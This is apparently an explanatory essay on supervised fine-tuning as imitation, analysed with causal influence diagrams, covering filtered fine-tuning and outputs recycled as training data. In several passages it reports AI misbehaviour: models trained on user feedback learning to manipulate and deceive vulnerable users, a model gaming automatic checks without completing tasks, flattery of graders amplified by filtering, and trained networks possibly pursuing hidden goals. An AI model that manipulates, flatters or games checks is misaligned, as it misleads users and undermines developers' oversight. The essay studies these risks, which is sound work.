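# Supervised fine-tuning as imitation: whose incentives does the model learn?

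## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer written by a person or another AI system, and train the model to reproduce those answers. This helps turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

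Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. This might give the model incentives of its own, or it might pass on the incentives of whoever wrote the answers. In the technical sense, an incentive is a way to do better on an objective by affecting or responding to some variable. It depends on the objective and its setting, and doesn't imply any feeling or wish. Determining which incentives the model learns requires knowing exactly what the training procedure scores.

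### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model first learns these probabilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token in web pages, books and code. The result is called a base model. Pre-training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on language-model training.

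The most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Lambert shows the same difference with real models, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B and the fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", both named George W. Bush, but Llama went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

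SFT keeps the loss function of pre-training, the number that training tries to reduce, but changes the text. Each example is now a prompt with its answer, and special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. The training code usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so the model learns to predict answers rather than prompts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, is also typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pre-training, according to the RLHF Book. SFT therefore adjusts a model that can already predict text, and much of what the model knows and can do was there before SFT began.

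### The log loss and its minimum

Call the prompt x and the answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The writer of the answer, human or machine, is the demonstrator. The log loss on this answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the demonstrator's tokens, summed over the answer:

L(x, y) = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the demonstrator answered the question about France with two tokens, "Paris" and the marker that ends the answer. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and gives the end marker a probability of 0.5 after "Paris". The loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. After some training, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. The probability of the whole answer rises from 0.10 to 0.72. Each training step moves the model's parameters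 a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.

One answer to one prompt makes it look as though training pushes toward certainty. Demonstrators disagree, though, and the loss then has its minimum somewhere else. Fix a single context, that is, a prompt and the part of the answer already written. Let q(a) be the share of demonstrators who write token a next, and p(a) the probability the model gives it. The expected loss at that point splits into two parts:

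− Σ q(a) log p(a) = − Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

The sum containing only q is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices. It measures how much those choices vary and doesn't depend on the model. The sum containing the ratio q/p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Substituting p(a)/q(a) for z gives Σ q(a) log [p(a)/q(a)] ≤ Σ [p(a) − q(a)] ≤ 0, where the sums run over tokens that demonstrators sometimes write. Equality holds only when p and q agree on every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution equals the demonstrators'. Since the loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens, a model that matches the demonstrators in every context also produces each whole answer as often as they do.

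Suppose 70 percent of demonstrators answer "Yes" when asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and 30 percent give the correct answer, "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.76. A model that gives "No" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 3.23.

The distribution q depends only on the text in the model's context, but a demonstrator may have used information that isn't in the prompt, whether they looked it up or already knew it. The loss is lowest when the model matches the average of its demonstrators' response distributions over everything they might have known. This causes a separate problem when the demonstrators had information the model lacks.

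Actual training only approximates this minimum. A dataset often holds a single answer to a given prompt, and a model with zero loss on that answer would put all its probability on one wording. Developers therefore limit how many times they train on the same data. The Allen Institute for AI made two passes over the SFT data for its fully open Olmo 3 models to avoid overfitting (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Meta made roughly one pass over each dataset for a model designed to run on consumer hardware, partly to preserve the variety of its outputs (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026).

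### Behavior cloning

This procedure is called behavior cloning in robotics, and the terms used there also apply to language models. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A demonstration is a record of what someone did in each situation. In the course notes *Imitation Learning*, Liu defines behavior cloning as choosing the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Maximizing the probability of the demonstrated tokens is the same as minimizing the log loss. Liu calls the demonstrator an "expert", but the mathematics doesn't require the demonstrator to have any expertise.

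Imitation learning can average conflicting demonstrations, a well-known defect that language models avoid. Liu describes a driving policy that outputs a single steering angle. Where some drivers turned left and others turned right, the policy learns the average and goes straight ahead, which no driver did. A language model gives each possible token its own probability, so it can learn both choices in proportion to how often they appear in the demonstrations. If some demonstrators wrote careful answers and others wrote careless ones, the model can produce each kind some of the time instead of blending them.

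A different defect does carry over. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that the demonstrator wrote. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself, so an early slip can lead it into contexts that no demonstration covered. In the standard analysis that Liu gives, an error rate of ε per step over T steps can lead to a total of order T²ε errors, compared with Tε if errors stay isolated. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer contains about one slip if slips stay isolated, but in the bad case everything after that slip is wrong too.

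The loss measures only resemblance to the demonstrations. If the demonstrator wrote "Paris", a model that puts its probability on "It is Paris" incurs a high loss, although the answer is just as true. The loss also falls as the model gives more probability to a falsehood the demonstrator wrote. Nor does the loss measure usefulness. Lambert remarks of pre-training that the most likely continuation is not always the most useful one, and SFT uses the same loss. Truth and usefulness can influence training only through the demonstrations developers choose, and even a perfect choice is not enough. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that a target answer may require knowledge the base model never properly absorbed. Training on it then favors answers that look valid over an admission of uncertainty.

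Reinforcement learning (RL), the other main method of training chat models, scores what the model itself writes. In the version Lambert describes, the training code draws a prompt, generates an answer with the current model, gets a score from a separate reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to where it was after SFT. This process needs no reference text, and the score can depend on whether the answer is true. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reward for factual questions of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns a higher average reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. The log loss used in SFT does not weigh these outcomes, because the demonstrator has already decided whether to answer. Unlike copying,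 RL also lets a model raise its score without doing what the developers wanted. During training, Beam repeatedly found new ways to pass automatic checks without completing the task, and the team kept revising the rubric that caught them.

### Where SFT sits in current training, and who writes the answers

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT by doing SFT on human demonstrations, then training a reward model, then running RL. InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later. The Olmo 3 Think models of late 2025 also start with SFT. They then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally RL on tasks that a program or another model can grade. Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.27 million SFT examples for the smaller Think model, many of which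 repeat a prompt with a different answer.

Other AI systems wrote most of those answers, and much of the text came from two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The prompts came from logs of real conversations and from existing collections. For part of the data, such as programming problems, the team kept only answers that passed automatic tests. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls synthetic data the dominant approach and sees a continuing need for human writers mainly on unfamiliar tasks, such as those in healthcare and law. A "demonstrator" in 2026 is therefore usually a model that was itself trained by RL or imitation.

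Later reports describe a smaller role for SFT. Reflection trained two versions of Beam separately, one for agentic tasks such as programming and one for conduct toward users. Each had a short SFT phase to fix formats and tool syntax and then RL, after which the team merged them. An earlier Beam model wrote the agentic version's demonstrations, and the team filtered them for correctness and quality. The other version's data includes handwritten examples in the small portion that teaches the model its identity. *Muse Glimmer 30B* combines synthetic and human-written data. Its team also collected answers from a larger Meta model and kept those with rewards above a threshold. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes two SFT stages that came after RL. The team found that SFT added new capabilities but could disturb the behavior RL had produced, so they averaged the model's parameters from before and after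 SFT to balance the two.

There are also signs that imitation eventually stops helping, even when the model being imitated is stronger. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model. On a set of benchmarks where Qwen3 averaged 83.2, the smaller model's average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that the Qwen3 answers were worse than the data the model had already imitated. When they instead used the same answers as the preferred responses in DPO, with rejected responses from a very weak model, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

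SFT still matters when RL follows it. Reflection's team modeled how the frequency of a behavior changes during RL, based on how common it is after SFT and how much better or worse it scores than the alternatives. Higher-scoring behaviors become more common and lower-scoring ones less common, while a behavior that doesn't affect the reward stays about as common as it was after SFT. The team applied the same reasoning to overall reward and fitted one constant on a single run. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains across 318 runs. If the equation is roughly right, habits learned from demonstrators can persist through a long RL phase when they don't affect the reward.

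That leaves two candidate answers to the question about incentives. One is that imitation creates no incentives of its own. The demonstrator's tokens are recorded before the model predicts them, so the model can't lower its loss by influencing the world. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, can be used to state this argument precisely and identify its assumptions. The other answer is that the model inherits its demonstrators' incentives. A person may write to satisfy a reviewer, and an AI system may write in the way that earned it reward. If such motives or pressures shaped the tokens, a model minimizes its loss by reproducing their effects. A tendency that arises this way is an inherited disposition, and a model could have many of them even if its own training objective gave it no incentive to influence anything.

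## Does an imitator gain anything by influencing the world?

The argument that a pure imitator gains nothing by influencing the world depends on where its training data came from and how the training code computes the loss. A causal influence diagram makes it possible to check each dependency separately.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision and the variables related to it. Decision nodes stand for what an agent (a person or a program) chooses, utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximize, and chance nodes for the other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing, and any other arrow means that one variable affects another.

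*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the students' test results, and those results are the utility. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't control it. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent research paper, which have no bearing on the test.

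The lecturer has a reason to use the decision to influence attendance. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can influence its utility by way of some variable X. Carey and colleagues had defined the idea a year earlier under the name "control incentive". Their definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through X. Take an alternative decision d, and let X_d be the value X would have under d. Now give X that value while the decision itself, and everything that doesn't depend on X, stays as it was. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the following holds for some d and for some observation o that can actually occur:

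E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the utility and U(X_d) is the utility after the change to X. If the lecture stays offline but attendance is set to what it would be if the lecture were online, test results change, so there is an incentive on attendance. Illness is the same whatever the lecturer decides, so the two sides are equal and there is no incentive on illness. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the utility.

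An instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path in the graph runs from the decision through X to the utility. *Agent Incentives* proves that this test is sound, so a missing path rules out an incentive whatever the probabilities and utilities are. It also proves that the test is complete, meaning that if the path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities produces an incentive, though a particular case may still lack one.

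### The diagram for supervised fine-tuning

In an influence diagram for one token of one training example, the demonstrator's next token is a chance node. It depends on the text so far (the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens) and on the demonstrator's knowledge, habits and aims, which also shaped those earlier tokens. The decision node is the model's probabilities for the next token, and the model observes only the text so far. The utility is minus the log loss, or log p(y), where y is the token the demonstrator wrote. Two arrows lead into the utility, one from the model's probabilities and one from the demonstrator's token.

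When the causal diagram includes users and the rest of the world, an arrow leads from the model's predictions to the users, who read what the model writes after deployment, and from there to whatever they do. This path never reaches the utility. To reach it, an arrow would have to lead from the users to the demonstrator's token or to the loss. The demonstrator wrote the token earlier, so later events can't affect it, and the training code computes the loss only from that recorded token and the model's probabilities.

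The demonstrator's token, knowledge and aims affect the loss, but no arrow leads to them from the model's predictions. The only directed path from the decision to the utility is the single arrow between them, so a model can lower its loss only by assigning better probabilities. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the same structure for supervised learning in general, where labels don't depend on the system's answers.

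The same is true of a whole answer, because the context for each later token contains the demonstrator's tokens and not the model's. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a common confusion on this point. A language model does learn to prepare for later tokens in its internal computations. When it reads "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, it begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". Training encourages this preparation because it improves later predictions of text that is already fixed, but it doesn't encourage the model to choose words that would make the text easier to predict.

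A model can also learn to predict the consequences of an action without benefiting from them. A model trained on letters and replies may learn that a certain kind of letter gets people to send money. That knowledge lowers its loss when it predicts the replies in the dataset, but sending such a letter to a real person would not lower it. *AI Safety* (2026) makes the same distinction for a proposed AI predictor that can forecast how an action would change the world but gains nothing in training by causing the change.

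Whether a predictor can gain by influencing the world depends on when its target comes into existence, and supervised learning alone doesn't guarantee that it can't. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, consider a question-answering system that predicts a stock price a week ahead and gets a reward if it is right. If traders read the answer, it affects the price and therefore the reward. A trusted system could predict a bankruptcy and cause it by scaring off investors. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, flips a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system is rewarded for accuracy. The system can then never earn a reward by changing the price. In SFT, too, the answers that users later read have no effect on the score, because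 the training code scores predictions against old text.

### The diagram for user ratings

Suppose a developer instead trains the model by reinforcement learning on ratings from its users. The model's answer is the decision, the user's beliefs, feelings and plans after reading it are a chance node, and the user's rating is the utility. A path now runs from the answer through the user's state of mind to the rating, so the model can have an instrumental control incentive on what the user believes and feels.

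Suppose users ask a model to assess their bad business plans. Honest criticism earns a positive rating half the time, and flattery earns one 80 percent of the time. The policy with the highest average rating always flatters. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on demonstrators who flatter in 10 percent of cases, the log loss is lowest when the model also flatters in 10 percent of cases. Users may still like flattery as much, but their reactions don't affect the loss.

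Helping a user and manipulating one look the same in the graph, since a correct answer also earns its rating by changing what the user believes. It takes experiments to show which of the two training produces. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to earn ratings by manipulating users, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this would happen with real ones.

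In many RL pipelines, a reward model scores the answer instead of a user. If developers train the reward model once and leave it fixed, the score depends only on the text, so the model can't raise it by influencing a user. It can still gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If developers keep collecting feedback on new outputs and updating the reward model, an answer can influence people's feedback and thereby change later rewards. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues include this path in their diagram of reward modeling.

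### What has to be true of the training data

The no-incentive result for SFT has four conditions:

1. Demonstrators write their answers in advance, without influence from the model's outputs.
2. The training code computes the loss on the demonstrator's own preceding text.
3. Nobody selects the data, or the trained model, by the results that outputs produce.
4. The model's outputs don't return as data for later training.

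An annotation team could break condition 1 without meaning to. If annotators correct the model's draft and submit the corrected version as the training target, the draft affects the target. A hurried annotator may leave errors in a draft that looks finished, and the model's loss is then low because the draft was convincing. This is the same kind of causal path as in the stock-price example, with an annotator in place of the traders.

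A small calculation shows the importance of condition 2. A user asks what to have for dinner. Sixty percent of demonstrators write "Try" and then one of eight dishes, each equally often. The other 40 percent write "Anything" and stop. After "Try", the loss on the next token is at least log 8, or 2.08. After "Anything", it can be zero. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "Try". In ordinary SFT, the lowest expected loss for a given p is

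− 0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p) + 0.6 × 2.08

The last term doesn't contain p, because the demonstrator's first token determines which second token the model must predict. The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, as it should be for an imitator. Suppose instead that the training code puts the model's own first token into the context, has a demonstrator continue from there, and adds up the losses. The model writes "Try" with probability p, so the last term becomes p × 2.08, and the minimum moves to p = 0.23. A model trained to minimize this total would answer "Anything" most of the time, because that makes the rest of the answer easy to predict. A comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same pressure in a model that predicts in two steps, and adds that blocking the relevant part of the gradient would remove this pressure.

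Condition 3 covers the choice among finished models as well as the choice of examples. Keeping only the answers that scored well changes the target from what demonstrators do to what worked. Now suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies on the same fixed demonstrations, tries them on users, and releases the copy with the best ratings. Every training step was pure imitation, but the released model was selected partly for how users reacted to it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) forbid this for the predictor they propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Under their rule, the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must not favor a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers.

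A diagram of a single prediction leaves out the developer who makes such choices. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a related warning about systems whose parts adapt to one another. In actor-critic learning, one component, the actor, picks actions that another component, the critic, scores highly. The critic learns to predict the real reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the actor's action through the environment to that score. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the environment, because the critic has adapted to what happens there. Similarly, a developer who adjusts the demonstrations after watching how users react can bring those reactions into training without changing the loss function.

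Condition 4 depends partly on what counts as one training process. If developers train a model on web pages that contain its predecessor's answers, the predecessor's outputs affect the new model's loss. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations into the dataset of a future run, since they can't affect the score in the current one. This removes the incentive within a run, but it doesn't rule out a tendency that spreads over several generations because each model's outputs carry it into the next dataset. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns more generally that the argument weakens when models train on AI-written text. One reader objects that learning from another model's text involves no loop, because the two models are distinct. The objection is right when the other model wrote its text beforehand and independently, since such text has the same place in the diagram as a person's.

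Current training pipelines often don't meet some of these conditions. For example, Beam's demonstrations are written by a model, and the answers in *Muse Glimmer 30B* are filtered by reward. The result describes pure imitation, but a pipeline with an SFT stage may include much more than imitation.

### Learning about the demonstrators

An imitator has no incentive to control anything, but it does have an incentive to learn about its demonstrators. Suppose half of the demonstrators who answer questions about a certain phone sell it, and they recommend it 95 percent of the time. The other half test phones for a magazine and recommend it 40 percent of the time. A model that can't tell who is writing does best by assigning a recommendation a probability of 0.675, for an expected loss of 0.63. If it can tell whether the writer's aim is to sell the phone or to test it, it can use 0.95 for sellers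 and 0.40 for testers, which lowers the expected loss to 0.44.

Training data rarely label a demonstrator's aims, but the earlier text contains clues. An answer that opens with "Our award-winning phone" probably comes from a seller. The second concept from *Agent Incentives*, the response incentive, applies here. There is a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the decision. In the lecture example, the lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so a good decision about putting the lecture online should depend on it. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance, so the decision can't respond to it.

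The graphical test for a response incentive has three conditions. A directed path must lead from the variable to something the agent observes. That observation must carry information about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations provide. And the decision must be able to affect the utility. A demonstrator's aims can meet all three, because they affect the opening words, the opening words help predict the next token, and the model's probabilities affect the loss. At the first token of an answer there may be no such incentive, because the model has seen only the prompt and nothing the demonstrator wrote. The model has to average over sellers and testers at that point, but it can distinguish them as the answer continues.

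The log loss therefore rewards a model for inferring what demonstrators want, including when they want to influence their readers. To predict a skilled salesperson well, a model may need to represent the salesperson's goal and how customers react. Whether the model also adopts that goal is a separate question.

A model with no control incentive can still influence people. If it copies persuasive answers, it will persuade some of the people who read them. The definition in *Agent Incentives* treats influence that doesn't serve the agent's utility as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader, more cautious notion of an incentive to influence that includes such cases. The distinction makes no difference to a user who buys the wrong phone, but it matters to a developer. The developer can address copied persuasion by changing the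 demonstrations, but has to change the training objective if that objective rewards persuasion.

### The objective and the trained network

The no-incentive argument is about the training objective and doesn't establish what a trained network internally pursues. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After deployment the parameters are fixed and nobody computes a loss, yet it can still be useful to describe the system as if it were maximizing its training objective. The description is good to the extent that it predicts behavior. They note that it doesn't reveal problems caused by limited reasoning or by unusual inputs that an imperfect system mishandles.

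The log loss also can't distinguish between networks that give the same probabilities in every training context. One network might have learned only to predict text, while another might predict the training text equally well but have also acquired a goal of its own, which it might pursue in situations the data never covered. Both have the same loss, so the objective doesn't favor the first. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that a model could end up valuing influence for its own sake even though influence never helped lower its loss. The argument removes one reason to expect this, which is that seeking influence would have helped in training.

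Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the probability that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. They group networks by their loss and ask what share of each group would be dangerous if the networks were drawn at random, before any training. Let R be the largest such share in any group, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a group. The probability is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

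The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that C and R are both small. The authors argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random networks almost never make, and that training without rewards for consequences wouldn't steer a network toward them. These are plausibility arguments, and the paper doesn't measure C or R for a real model. They also apply less well to SFT, which starts from a pre-trained language model and trains only for imitation, than to the proposed predictor. That predictor doesn't start from such a model, and its training data distinguish established facts from things people said, so that it doesn't simply learn to talk like people.

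## What changes when answers are selected by their results?

Developers often choose a model's training answers by their results. They sample several answers to each prompt, score them, discard the low-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on the rest with the ordinary log loss. Many then repeat the procedure with the improved model. This is outcome-filtered imitation, and its most common form is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The argument that an imitator gains nothing by influencing the world assumes that nobody chooses its training answers by their results.

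*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) selected answers by their results to teach a model to reason. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning before answering each question, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. They fine-tuned the model on that text, then used the fine-tuned model to write the reasoning for the next round. Problems the model never solved added no training data, so they showed it the correct answers to those as hints and trained it on the resulting reasoning with the hints removed. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the final model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

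Meta selected answers using a reward model trained on human preferences instead of an answer key. In *Llama 2* (2023), the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the new training target. Meta used only this method after SFT for the first several versions of the chat model, and the paper lists it as one of "two RL algorithms". For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt.

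More recent pipelines combine filtering with conventional reinforcement learning (RL). For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model partway through RL generated about 600,000 filtered reasoning examples, which made up three quarters of a later SFT dataset. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, has a similar stage between two rounds of RL. The RL-trained model generates four reasoning traces per query, and about a million traces pass the filters. The team then trains a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on them. This copy imitates answers that a reward has influenced twice, first by training the model that generated them and then by selecting among its outputs.

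The selection of examples can matter more than the imitation. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 examples of the model's own work on agentic tasks. The model's average benchmark score was 0.421 when the examples were filtered for quality and 0.205 when it trained on the same number of unfiltered examples.

### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected score of the model's answers. Take one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the original source, whether a person or a model, writes answer y, let p(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives it, and let R(y) be its score, which must not be negative. If the model never writes an answer that the source would never write, its expected score is

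J = Σ p(y) R(y) = Σ π(y) [p(y) / π(y)] R(y)

For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Substituting p(y)/π(y) for z gives

J ≥ Σ π(y) R(y) log p(y) + C

where C = Σ π(y) R(y) [1 − log π(y)], which doesn't depend on the model. The sum in front of C is a log likelihood in which each answer counts in proportion to its score. If the score is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected answers drop out, and what remains is the acceptance rate times the average log probability of the accepted answers. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers maximizes exactly that. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, draw this conclusion from a bound that RL researchers had known for years. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise files filtered behavior cloning under "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

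When p equals π, the two sides of the inequality are equal and so are their gradients. So if the model wrote the answers itself, the first small step of fine-tuning is a step of ordinary RL. Zelikman and colleagues make the same connection starting from the standard RL gradient, where giving wrong answers a score of zero removes their contribution, just as deleting them would.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 20 flatter the grader and 80 are plain. The grader accepts 80 percent of the flattering answers and 40 percent of the plain ones, so 16 flattering and 32 plain answers go into the new training set. One third of that set is flattering, and a model that imitates it well will flatter a third of the time. The expected acceptance rate rises from 48 to 53 percent.

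A policy optimized only for acceptance would always flatter and reach 80 percent. One round of filtered fine-tuning doesn't produce that policy, because 32 of the 48 targets are plain and the log loss becomes infinite if the model gives plain answers no probability. The lower bound is tight at the starting model and loosens as training moves the model away from that point. In an example from Qin and Springenberg, one lever always pays and another pays half the time. Someone who pulls both equally often and then imitates only the successful pulls will still choose the worse lever a third of the time, because the filter has removed the record of its failures.

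One round of filtering is also exactly optimal for a certain RL objective. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates an old result about rejection sampling. If each sample is accepted with probability exp[(r − r_max)/α], where r is its reward and r_max is the maximum reward, the accepted samples follow the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. In the flattery example, with the logarithm of the acceptance rate as the reward and α = 1, the optimal share of flattering answers is one third.

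### One filter or many rounds

The bound holds no matter who wrote the answers, but it matters a great deal whether they came from people or from the model being trained. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) distinguishes SFT in the usual sense, where the data source is fixed and independent of the model, from SFT on answers the model generates.

If 100 people wrote the answers in the example, the filter selects among dispositions those people already had. The flatterers' share of the answers rises from a fifth to a third. Training again on the same 48 answers doesn't change that share, because nothing the model writes affects what it later learns from.

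If the model wrote the answers, the next round starts from the new proportions. Of 100 new answers, about 33 are flattering and 67 aren't. The grader accepts about 27 of each, so half of the second training set is flattering. Each round doubles the odds of a flattering answer, because the grader accepts flattering answers twice as often as others. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which half of each training set is unfiltered human answers, a fifth of them flattering. The numbers are correct if the model matches its training data perfectly and the grader's acceptance rates stay the same.

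| Round | Same accepted human answers every time | Model's own accepted answers | Half own accepted answers, half unfiltered human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 34% |
| 5 | 33% | 89% | 36% |
| 10 | 33% | over 99% | 37% |

After t rounds of training on its own accepted answers, the model's probability for an answer is proportional to its original probability times the acceptance rate to the power t. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a person picks one favorite from a very large number of candidates each time, t rounds of retraining give the same result as RL with a divergence penalty of weight 1/t. The penalty for moving away from the original model therefore shrinks with every round. The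 paper also proves that variation in the reward eventually disappears, leaving only outputs with the highest reward the first model could reach.

The share of flattering answers can grow faster when the developer keeps only the top-ranked of many answers. If a reward model always ranks flattering answers above plain ones and the developer keeps the best of ten, the flattering share rises from 20 to 89 percent in one round, because a plain answer is kept only when all ten are plain. With the accept-or-reject grader in the table, reaching that share takes five rounds.

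The effects of earlier selection carry over even when each round of training starts from the original base model, because the latest model still generates the new examples. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the base model to avoid overfitting, and *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, does so to avoid drift in the optimization. Keeping the examples from earlier rounds, as *CUA-Master* also does, slows the amplification. In the flattery example, the share after two rounds would be 42 percent instead of 50. Meta also brought back old answers, but did so because a version of Llama 2 trained only on its predecessor's samples had become worse at writing rhymes.

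A filter amplifies only what affects the score. If graders accept formal and informal answers equally often, and formality is unrelated to anything else they notice, the share of formal answers stays the same on average over any number of rounds. Flattery becomes more common in the example because the graders respond to it, even though no one intends this. Checking answers against a key leaves less room for this, but not every filter does so. One of the filters in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favors queries on which the model's retained answers agree, so on its own it would also favor mistakes the model makes consistently.

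The strength of the effect depends on the number of rounds, and a few rounds of filtering can fall well short of full RL. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared filtered fine-tuning with RL on a synthetic counting task, using the same 4-billion-parameter base model, prompts and answer-checking program for both. The base model got 67.3 percent of test problems right. One round of filtered fine-tuning left it at 66.9 percent, while RL raised it to 77.8 percent. Three rounds of filtering, with new samples each time, reached 70.1 percent, which closed about 30 percent of the gap between one round and RL. The RL run drew fresh samples from the current model at each of its 300 steps and also learned from failures. In a related run with a wider mix of prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter were for hard problems, so filtered fine-tuning mostly trained the model on what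 it could already do. These results come from one task and one small model, but they are a reason not to treat a single filtering pass as equivalent to a long RL run.

### The path from answer to score

Repeated filtering adds a path to the influence diagram for pure SFT. The model's answer affects the grader's opinion, that opinion determines whether the answer becomes a training target, and the training targets determine how the next model answers.

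Within a single round, the accepted answers are fixed, so the model still gains nothing by impressing the grader. An incentive appears when the diagram covers several rounds, with the model's way of answering as the decision and the expected score as the utility. The grader's opinion then lies on the path from the decision to the utility, so the model can have an instrumental control incentive on that opinion, as in RL on user ratings. If a program scores the answers by running tests, the path goes through the test results instead of anyone's beliefs, and the incentive is to pass the tests, by solving the problem or by some other means.

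When humans write the answers being filtered, selection can't reinforce the model's own outputs, because the model wrote none of the answers. It may still learn to copy flattery that worked on the graders.

### Published answers as training data

A model's outputs can return as training data even if the developer doesn't set up a filter. Users post a model's answers online, where the developer's next web crawl picks them up, or they approve a conversation that the developer later adds to an SFT dataset. This reuse adds an arrow to the diagram from the users' actions to the recorded tokens in a later training set, which creates a path from one model's answers, through its users, to the next model's loss.

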